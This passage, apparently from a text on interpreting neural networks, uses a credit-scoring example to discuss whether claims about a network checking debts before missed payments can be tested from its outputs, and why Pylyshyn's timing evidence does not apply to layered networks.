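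Even claims about the order of steps can sometimes be tested from outputs. Knowing only that the network checks debts before missed payments would not let us predict anything about its outputs. But if the network, like the tree, also stops considering other facts once it finds that debts are too high, adding missed payments to the first applicant's record should leave the score at exactly 100. If the score changes, the network did not stop at the debt check. If it stays the same, the network may have stopped there, or it may have processed the missed payments and given them no weight for applicants with high debts. Timing, which Pylyshyn used as evidence about people's mental steps, would not distinguish these two possibilities, because an ordinary layered network performs the same operations for every application.
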